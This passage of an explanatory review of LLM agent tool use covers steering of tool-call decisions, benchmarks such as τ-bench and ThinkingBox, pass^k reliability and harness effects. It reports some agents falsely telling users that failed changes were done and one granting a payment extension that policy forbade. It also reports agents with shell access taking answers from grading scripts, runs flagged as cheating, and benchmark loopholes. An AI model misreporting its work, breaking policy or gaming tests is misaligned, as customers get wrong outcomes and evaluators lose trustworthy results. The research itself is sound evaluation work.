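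Steering also has a simpler explanation, at least at the last layer, where it works like a bias on the first token of the answer. Directly forcing the target's first token switched at least as many calls as steering did. Steering also couldn't turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, because both names start with "get" and the edit affected only that first token. But in the middle layers, the steering direction switched more calls than a direction that only raises the target name's score. Removing the part of the steering direction that raises the names' scores left 92% to 100% of the switches in those layers intact. Some of the choice is therefore already present before the model starts producing the name.

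The researchers also tried to use the vectors to catch mistakes. If a request lies almost equally close to two tool vectors, the model may be about to pick the wrong one. They measured how well this separates wrong calls from right ones using AUROC, as Ye and colleagues did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On BFCL, the vectors scored 0.74 to 0.79 for three models. These figures rest on only 10 to 19 errors per model, and most of the apparent skill comes from the makeup of the data. Nearly all the errors involved tool lists for which several tools had example requests, and predicting errors from that fact alone, without any model, scored 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the vectors scored 0.51 to 0.63, little better than guessing.

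### Turning the call rate up and down

In August 2026, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, made the decision to call adjustable. They ranked a few thousand questions by the probability that the model would open a call, and subtracted the average hidden state of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked ones. They then added a multiple of this vector, α, at every token:

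h′ = h + αv

In five open models, setting α to −2 reduced the call rate to zero. At +2, the rate reached 82% in Qwen3-4B and 100% in the other four. The vector had little effect on which tool Qwen3-4B used, since 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems still went to the calculator. When α was too large, models wrote malformed calls or named tools that didn't exist.

A developer could use this to correct a model that calls too rarely. On questions about obscure people and things, Qwen3-4B almost never searched and answered 29% correctly. With a positive α and a live search tool, it answered 56% correctly. But it was then making about 1.1 searches per question, so the gain mostly reflects how much searching helps with obscure facts. An instruction to search every time might have done nearly as well. As α rose, the extra calls were concentrated on the least-known subjects, where the model was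 most likely to be wrong.

### Does the call follow from need?

These experiments are good evidence that an internal state causes the call. Changing the hidden state along one direction starts or stops calls, while random changes of the same size almost never do. Researchers need access to a model's weights to make such changes, so they steered only open models, none with more than about 30 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same test on the leading commercial models.

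An internal state that causes a tool call need not be a judgement that the model needs the tool. To be such a judgement, it would have to depend on what the model can do without the tool and what the tool would add. The verb pairs can't show this, because changing the verb changes what the user wants but not what the model can do. Gong and colleagues also didn't check whether the calls were useful. The extra searches for obscure subjects are better evidence of this dependence, but an unfamiliar name might trigger a search without any estimate of what the model can answer.

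Cheng and colleagues looked directly for a link in the hidden state between needing a tool and calling one. They trained one simple classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model needed a tool, by their ten-attempt definition, and another to predict whether it would call one. Both were often accurate. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and the two directions should be similar if the call follows from need. In the late layers at the last token, where the model chooses its first word, they were nearly at right angles. In most of the wrong choices, the classifier for need was right, but the model's action didn't match its prediction.

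Sun and colleagues could also predict whether a model needed a tool before it wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. They conclude that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. Two results support the practical part of that claim. When Sun and colleagues used the prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points. Cheng and colleagues used their classifier to force or block the call tag, which reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on new arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%.

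The evidence isn't strong enough to say that the model "knows" when to call a tool. A classifier can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. The hidden state may also record only that a task looks difficult, as a long sum with large numbers does. Cheng and colleagues found it harder to predict whether a tool was needed for factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are. Sun and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, using it gave 82.2% correct answers, compared with 84.8% for the original classifier, which was trained on need. They accept that this result doesn't rule out surface difficulty as the explanation. On ordinary question sets, the original classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a comparable limit for two other models, with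 wrong predictions for about a quarter of steps and errors in both directions.

The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that reason in text before they act. Before a model wrote any reasoning, a classifier could predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering at full strength reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push, and the models often justified the new decision in their written reasoning. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered. When the researchers steered it towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume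 to 100.

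## Do correct calls add up to a finished task, and can it be repeated?

A series of valid calls can still leave a task undone. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an engineering post from August 2026, gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request. But the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. A test that checked only the conversation, or only the validity of each call, could pass this attempt.

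### Checking the records

Comparing calls with an answer key works even less well for a whole task than for a single call. One agent might read the support ticket before the booking, another might skip a redundant lookup, and a third might repeat a lookup after a temporary error. All three could finish the task, but at most one would match a key with a fixed sequence of calls. Researchers therefore compare the backend state, the contents of the databases and records that tool calls can change.

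Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied this method to customer service, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a set of tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. When the conversation ends, software computes a score:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. If either is 0, the attempt fails.

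In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. To succeed, the agent must therefore make only one change to the database, returning the bottle, and its messages must contain both amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up any information along the way.

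This comparison works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. They also note that a matching database may not be enough for success. An agent might break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm, and the database would still match.

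The check is good at catching wrong changes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes replaying a successful attempt with one corrupted database write, which lowered the score from 1 to 0. But an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 shop tasks, because they require no change and no particular text. The problem is worse on the airline tasks, where an agent that stops immediately scores 38%, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). That is higher than the roughly 35% GPT-4o scored in the original experiments. Leaving the database alone is sometimes right, for example when the policy forbids a refund, but the score doesn't show whether the agent refused for a good reason or never started.

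Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong expected outcomes or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and accuracy rose for every model they compared. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a way to look for such errors, in which two language models review the record of each failed attempt along with the policy and the answer key. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably met the customer's request and failed because of a flaw in the task or the key.

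*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added customers who have to do part of the work themselves. In its telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone when the agent suggests it. The checks then test the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Models did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. The simulated customers also made mistakes, with a critical error rate of 6% in the telephone tasks and 12% in the original shop tasks. These mistakes limit how often even a perfect agent could succeed. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the benchmark's latest version includes more than 75 corrections to the shop and airline tasks, so older scores aren't directly comparable with new ones.

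### 507 tasks, twenty attempts each

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, give a fuller account of ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for testing agents, and of the benchmark built on it. The benchmark has 507 tasks from five invented businesses: an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. One attempt works like this:

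1. The harness creates a fresh copy of the company's records and starts the tools, so nothing from an earlier attempt remains.
2. A simulated user sends a fixed opening request, which often leaves out something the agent needs.
3. The agent asks questions, looks things up and changes records. It has to follow the company's policy, which runs to between 945 and 3,684 words.
4. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user. It has a private list of facts and should reveal each one only when the agent asks for it.
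5. At the end, hidden checks compare the records with the expected ones. A missing, wrong or extra change fails the attempt.

In 30 tasks, a language model also judges one point about the agent's final message, such as whether the agent told the hotel guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. In the other 477 tasks, the agent can misreport what it did and still pass. Every task has a single correct final state, so the benchmark leaves out work with several defensible outcomes. The user is also unusually easy to deal with, because it never changes its mind and isn't supposed to misremember anything.

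Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times, or 10,140 attempts per model. These repeats allow two measurements that are impossible with a single attempt.

### At least once, or every time

Programmers often use pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. It suits code generation, where tests can pick out the one program that works. For tasks such as booking a flight, where a system can't make several bookings and keep the best, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the share of tasks that a system solves in all k attempts. With k = 1, both equal the average success rate, pass@1.

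Suppose a system attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The first subtracts the share that contain only failures. With five attempts and three successes, for example, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Three of the pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

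Two systems with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose each of the systems below faces ten tasks.

| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves each task 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always solves seven tasks, never the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The 17% is 0.7 to the fifth power. The first system can do every task, but none reliably. The second can't do three of the tasks at all, but once a developer knows which three, people can handle those and leave the rest to the system.

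### What the repeats revealed

The table gives results for five of the models. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last two are numbers of tasks out of 507.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Solved every time | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50 | 79.09 | 47.53 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 30.62 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31 | 71.01 | 46.89 | 231 | 147 |
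| Kimi K3 | 57.37 | 93.89 | 17.60 | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 89.35 | 10.93 | 38 | 54 |

Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly nine in ten tasks at least once, but very few of them every time. Claude Opus 5 solved far more tasks every time, though it solved fewer at least once.

Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. It solved 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, its chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.665 to the 20th power, about 0.03%, and it would probably not have solved any task every time. Of its roughly 3,400 failed attempts, 2,120 (62%) were on the 106 tasks that it never solved. For Qwen3.8-27B, the tasks it never solved account for only 22% of the failures. Most of the 106 tasks can be solved, because Kimi K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks in the whole benchmark and so must have solved at least 75 of the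 106 at least once.

The pass^20 scores seem to come from two different formulas. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the formula above counts a task only if all 20 succeeded, which would give Qwen3.8-27B 38 / 507 = 7.5%, not 10.93%. Li and colleagues say they used (c/n)^k instead, which gives partial credit. A task with 19 successes adds 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36% of a task. This is also why Microsoft gave GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25% in August and the paper gives it 30.62%, although both report the same 128 tasks solved every time. Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 / 507, so it seems to be the only score from the strict formula. By the strict count, GPT-6 Astra scores 45.6% and Kimi K3 13.4%, so Opus 5's lead is a little larger than in the table.

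Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user, whose wording varies between attempts and which sometimes makes things up. Two language models checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for claims that neither its private facts nor the conversation supported. People who reviewed 60 of the flagged replies agreed with only about half of the flags. The flag rate was 1.7% in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, so the simulated user may account for part of GPT-5.4's lower repeatability.

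Much simpler tests don't show most of the differences between these models. Li and colleagues also gave eight of them a set of short Python problems, each posed as a single request. The eight models scored between 90.7% and 95.2% on these problems, compared with 19.3% to 66.5% on the business tasks.

### Training on finished tasks

ThinkingBox's pass-or-fail verdict can also serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks outside the benchmark. They left out tasks that the model almost always or almost never solved, because a model learns little from such tasks under GRPO.

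Training raised pass@1 from 51.70% to 60.78%. The model improved in all five businesses, most in the bank's support tasks, where it went from 47.9% to 62.4%. It overtook GPT-6 Astra by 2.5 points, but that lead is small next to standard errors of 1.7 and 2.0 points. The repeated-attempt results leave out the trained model, so it isn't clear whether training made its successes more repeatable or only more frequent. The model also trained in the same kind of environment it was tested in, so some of the gain may not carry over to other software.

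### Errors behind a polite ending

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four categories. The last two columns give percentages of failures, first averaged over 14 models and then for Claude Opus 5 alone.

| Category | What happened | Average | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A tool returned an error or a lookup failed, and the agent didn't recover | 79.9 | 96.4 |
| Wrong state update | A change went through, but it was the wrong change | 10.3 | 2.0 |
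| Incomplete user resolution | The agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory answer | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| No state-changing action | The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9 | 0.8 |

Another result is hard to reconcile with the first row, which suggests that the agents can't operate their tools. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 84.9% ended with a final message that marked the task as done and asked no question. In 80.9% of the failures, the agent ended this way and had also called a tool that changes records. In 67.2%, both were true and the last tool result contained no explicit error.

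Both results can be true because "tool usage" covers much more than malformed calls, and because the categories are applied in a fixed order of priority. An attempt with an unrecovered error goes into the first category, tool usage, whatever else went wrong. In one example, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to make changes. The agent correctly found that the employee qualified and called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had some kind of access. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new one and recorded the change in a support ticket. Instead, it told the employee that it had updated the access. Although the call was well formed and the attempt ended cleanly, it counts as a tool-usage failure because the agent never recovered from the error.

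Such cases must be common, because if the 79.9% and the 67.2% described the same attempts, at least 47% of failures would belong to both groups. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of models, so the 47% is only a rough figure.

Other failures produce no error message. In one, a customer of the insurer asks for more time to pay $210. The agent looks up her history, which shows two such arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allows her. It then grants a third, and every tool call returns success. Across the 12 models, 43% of failures left an unwanted extra change in the records.

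The checks enforce the company's rules, and a customer may not notice when an agent breaks them. One shopper asked for an update on a support ticket about a missing parcel, got an accurate answer and said this solved the problem. The attempt still failed because the shop's policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold.

### Do small errors multiply?

A common argument says that agents must fail at long tasks because small errors multiply. If a task has n steps, every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, then

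P(success) = pⁿ

If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. These figures are correct only if steps fail independently and one failed step makes the whole task fail, and these assumptions are often wrong.

An agent that notices an error can often repair it. Suppose each step fails with probability e, and the agent repairs a share r of these failures before they do any damage. The chance of success becomes

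P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With ten steps and a 10% error rate, repairing 80% of the errors raises the success rate from 35% to 82%.

ThinkingBox's records suggest that recovery is common. Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.38 tool calls and 1.68 tool errors per attempt, so about 16% of its calls returned an error. If every error were fatal and errors were independent, it would finish only about 16% of its attempts (0.838^10.38 ≈ 0.16), but it finished 66.5%. Errors probably bunch together in the attempts that fail rather than occurring independently, which would explain part of the difference without any recovery.

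The number of steps also predicts difficulty poorly. Across 14 models, the average pass@1 was 58.8% on the shop's tasks, which take 4.4 actions on average. If success depended only on length, this would imply a success rate of about 89% per action, and the models would solve 57% of the insurer's tasks, which take 4.7 actions, and 35% of the hotel company's, which take 8.8. They actually solved 39.6% of the hotel tasks and 33.2% of the insurance tasks, which were the hardest of all.

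Recovery depends on seeing the error and still being able to undo it. An agent that gets an error message has a chance to recover, but the third payment extension produced only reports of success. Some actions are also final, such as modifying a pending order in τ-bench's shop, which an agent can do only once and so can't correct with a second modification. An undetected mistake can also make later ones more likely, as Noorain and colleagues found for two of the models in their chains of calls. The formula fits best when steps are hard to check and reverse, and it can greatly underestimate the chance of success when software reports problems and lets the agent try again.

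### Fifteen models over two years

Solving a task every time is only one part of reliability. A customer may word the same request differently, or a tool may fail halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all:

- Consistency has four metrics. They compare repeated attempts by their outcomes, their mix of actions, the order of those actions and their cost.
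- Robustness has three. They measure how much of an agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the request.
- Predictability also has three. One tests whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, one tests whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and one combines the two.
- Safety has two, which are how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

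The overall score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web searches and files. Each model made five attempts at each task.

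If an agent solves a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two imaginary systems above, the one that solves every task 70% of the time would score 0.16 over many attempts, and the other would score 1. An earlier version of the study had a mistake in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, but the group has since corrected it.

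Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

Part of that narrowness comes from how the score works. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent on the tracker has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The robustness metrics also compare an agent only with its own normal performance. A weak model can therefore start with a high score and have little room to improve. The small gains in the overall score don't show that newer agents are hardly more useful. Some parts of the score improved clearly, above all the match between confidence and success.

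Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but carry them out in a different order. For example, an agent might look up the customer, then the order, and then issue a refund, but look up the order first on the next attempt. The mix of actions is identical, so the metric for mix is 1. The metric for order takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides it by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that is 1 minus 2/3, or 0.33. All 15 agents scored higher on mix than on order, by 0.09 to 0.19. Some difference is expected because the order metric is stricter, and swapping two lookups is often harmless.

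In the robustness tests, 12 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed at random with a probability of 20%. Surprisingly, rewording the request without changing its meaning often did more harm, and the agents then kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy. This matters in practice because users phrase the same request in different ways.

The good results with failing tools are consistent with ThinkingBox, where unrecovered tool errors dominate the failures, because the two kinds of error differ. Repeating the call usually works if a tool fails at random one time in five. But when a tool rejects a request to grant an employee access because the employee already has some, the agent has to understand why and change its approach.

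Confidence scores are of limited use for finding failed attempts. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models, particularly Claude models, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. But on τ-bench, most models were about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to tell the difference. If an agent rates its confidence at 70% on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its ratings are accurate on average but don't help anyone decide which results to check.

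The study has limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are few. Each benchmark used only one harness, and another might have given different results. A language model judged safety. The researchers also set the models' sampling temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from token choice. Agents in ordinary use may therefore be less consistent. Princeton reports that flaws in the GAIA harness gave agents three ways to reach the correct answers, including through copies of the test on public websites, and that the final version of the study closes these loopholes.

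### Would better models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability as long as models sometimes fail. One model may fail on a fixed set of tasks that developers can identify, while another fails on different tasks each time. They accept that a model that never fails would need no separate measure, since it would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report complete certainty every time. But current models are far from this, and they expect researchers to keep building harder tests as models improve.

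Their own data partly support the objection. On the tracker, the four most accurate agents also have the highest overall reliability, so greater capability does seem to improve reliability somewhat. ThinkingBox shows that the connection can be weak. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart in pass@1, less than the margin of error, but Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time and GPT-5.4 only 128. GPT-6 Astra was seven points less accurate than GPT-5.4 but solved 231 tasks every time.

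How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the result before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is right nine times in ten. If an agent with the same accuracy issues refunds unchecked, one customer in ten gets the wrong outcome, and nobody knows in advance which one.

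## How much of the result belongs to the software around the model?

A language model with a calculator can correctly answer 4,738 × 9,164 even if it can't multiply. It writes `multiply(4738, 9164)`, the harness runs the calculator and returns 43,419,032, and the model copies the number into its answer. This shows that the model can recognise a multiplication, pass the right numbers and use the result. Testing whether it can multiply requires running it without the calculator.

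Other tools divide the work differently. With a search engine, a right answer about yesterday's election shows that the model wrote a useful query and found the answer in the results, not that it already knew who had won. A database stores the facts, filters them and adds them up, but the model has to turn the user's question into a query, which can be hard. If the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the model supplies the method. In general, the more of the solution the request contains, the more the model contributed. For example, a model contributes more by writing a program that multiplies digit by digit than by calling `multiply`, which leaves all the steps to the software.

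### Why credit the system at all?

A model's capability therefore differs from that of the whole system, which also includes the harness and the tools. There is a good case for caring mostly about the system, because that is what affects people. A customer who receives a refund doesn't care which component calculated the amount. A bank assessing what damage an agent could do has to consider the agent with the tools it will have when it runs. We judge people similarly, and don't think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet.

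Nobody can test a model with nothing around it, either, because every score depends on a prompt, a decoder and a limit on output length. What people call a model's own score is therefore the score of a very small system that includes the model.

A system's score doesn't carry over when one of its parts changes. A company that replaces its harness or moves to a cheaper model needs to know how much each part contributed to the score. Claims about what a model has learned also can't rest on steps that other software carried out. The best evidence of each part's contribution comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it.

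### Renaming the tools

A harness can show the model substitute tool names and translate them back to the originals before it runs a call. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, used this to give small models tool names that the models would have generated themselves. The model generates 32 names from a tool's description. Software then counts how many of the other names differ from each one by only a few characters, and keeps the name with the most near-copies. A tool called "Figlet", which turns text into lettering made of keyboard characters, became `ascii_converter`.

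The model's weights and the tools' descriptions stayed the same. The figures are percentages of correct responses:

| Model and test | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, recognising that no tool fits | 43.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing several tools | 78.7 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing one of many tools | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, choosing several tools | 75.1 | 72.6 |
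| Llama-3.1-8B, finishing τ-bench shop tasks | 9.7 | 11.1 |

Better names helped far more with single choices than with whole tasks, which can fail for many other reasons. With the better names, Llama-3.1-8B invented plausible names for nonexistent tools 80% less often in the tool-selection tests.

Lee, Song and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's familiarity with the new names from pretraining. A simpler explanation is that many of the old names were bad. Three people with programming experience compared the names without knowing which were new, and preferred the new one in about half of the judgements and the old one in about a tenth. Llama-3.1-8B also gained 8.1 points on one test with names chosen by Qwen2.5-7B, nearly as much as the 8.9 points it gained with its own. The two models may share naming habits, but the result would be the same if both had chosen clearer names.

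### A shell instead of sixty tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) varied the tools available to the model and kept the prompts and stopping rules otherwise the same. One arrangement offered only typed tools, such as `gitlab_create_issue`, which have a fixed schema for each action. Another offered only bash, a shell that runs whatever commands and programs the model writes. A third offered both.

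The team, most of them at Microsoft, used two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents has 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Scores are percentages and include partial credit.

| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
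| Typed tools and bash | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Bash only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 24.1% of tasks with typed tools and 50.6% when bash replaced them, so a test with only typed tools would have made the model look about half as capable. The switch to bash also cut the estimated cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37.

Part of the gap may come from limits in the typed tools the researchers built. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which don't cover everything an agent can reach through the shell. APEX-Agents came with 20 typed tools, and bash added only 4.8 to 7.4 points there. But the tasks also differ, and the researchers suggest that a shell helps more with coding and moving between applications than with professional judgement.

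A shell also gives an agent more ways to cheat. During development, some agents took answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were on a public website, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The researchers blocked both shortcuts before the reported runs. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of bash would have come from access to the answers.

### A runbook that won't let the agent stop

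Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *StateM* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 424 of 445 attempts (95.3%) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The same model's published score in an ordinary harness was 84.9%.

StateM adds a runbook, a file that divides the work into phases such as planning, execution and review. Each phase has its own instructions and checks that the agent must pass before moving on. Software verifies some of these checks, while others only require the agent to confirm that it has done something. In one task, the agent has to set up a web server that publishes files sent to it through Git, a system for sharing code. GPT-5.5 could configure every part but failed all five attempts in the ordinary harness, because it didn't reliably test whether the parts worked together. The runbook required it to send a file and fetch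 the published copy before finishing, and all five attempts succeeded. With the runbook, the harness partly determined when the work was ready, instead of leaving that decision entirely to the model.

The table gives percentages of successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Model | Without StateM | With StateM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7 | 85.4 |
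| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same runbook | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7 | 88.1 |

These figures need some discounting. Reviewers flagged nine of the successful GPT-5.6 Sol attempts as possible cheating. Excluding the four that Qin and colleagues agree shouldn't count lowers the score to 94.4%, and excluding all nine lowers it to 93.3%. The baselines for the three GPT models are published results, not new runs under matched conditions. The researchers ran the DeepSeek baseline themselves, and the original runbook didn't help that model.

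The researchers also developed the runbook by studying failures on Terminal-Bench itself. For some tasks that involved editing DNA sequences, the runbook came to include a convention that the grading program used but the instructions never mentioned. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers wrote new runbooks using some of the tasks in BusinessBench, which covers several kinds of office and programming work, and kept the rest for testing. The score rose from 86.1% to 91.7% on the tasks used for development, but only from 84.7% to 85.2% on the others, averaged over the kinds of task. Scores on budget approvals rose by 12 points, while scores on two kinds of task fell. StateM therefore shows that a harness can add about ten points when people have fitted it to the work, but not that it would add as much elsewhere.

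### A payment and a lost reply

Suppose an agent sends a bill payment and the bank carries it out, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, which it would also have seen if the payment had never gone through. Trying again could pay the bill twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid. Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability* that no model can be sure of acting correctly here, however good its reasoning, because the information it needs isn't in its input.

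Developers can fix the interface by letting the agent check whether the payment went through or by making a repeated request harmless. For example, they can give each payment an identifier so that the bank ignores duplicates. The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve this problem for them, because whether a repeat is safe depends on the application.

Wang tested such features with GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the model, the task and the deliberately introduced fault the same.

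| Fault | What the better interface added | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The call is interrupted | A way to resume it | Recovery: +100 |
| The program running the call loses its memory | A lasting record of the call | Recovery: +100 |
| The action succeeds but the reply is lost | Protection against duplicates | Duplicate actions: −56.9 |
| Data or permissions change midway | A check before the action takes effect | Unsafe actions: −50.0 |
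| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A way to verify the real one | False final claims: −27.8 |

The two largest effects are hardly surprising. The fault always occurred, and only one of the two interfaces provided a way to recover from it, so the recovery rate rose from 0% to 100%. The figures don't measure how often such faults happen in real services. Most models handled the random tool failures in the Princeton reliability study well, but there an agent could usually recover by trying again.

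The effect in the last row depends most on the model. Verification reduced false claims by 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously enough to avoid these errors. A good interface can therefore prevent some errors that a careful model would avoid without it, but even a careful model can't recover a call if the interface gives it no way to resume.

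### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Published comparisons seem to conflict on how much the harness, the software around the model, affects results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a programming benchmark when they used the same harness. In other published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

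Both can be right, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses are in the comparison. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a standard way to divide up the scores:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is positive when a harness suits a particular model better than it suits the others. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each scored on TheAgentCompany with typed tools only and with bash only, and the four scores average 56.7. Averaged over both sets of tools, Opus 4.8 is 0.5 points above this and GPT-5.5 is 0.5 below. Averaged over both models, bash is 11.6 above and typed tools are 11.6 below. The remaining 0.7 is interaction or chance. The tools seem to explain almost all the variation in scores, but only because the two models are about equally good. If a tiny model had replaced GPT-5.5, the model effect would have been much larger.

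The interaction between model and harness affects rankings. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Kimi K3 scored about 7 points lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, than the averages for that model and that harness would predict. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of two models on the same benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that rankings of models alone are less reliable than they look when the scores come from different harnesses.

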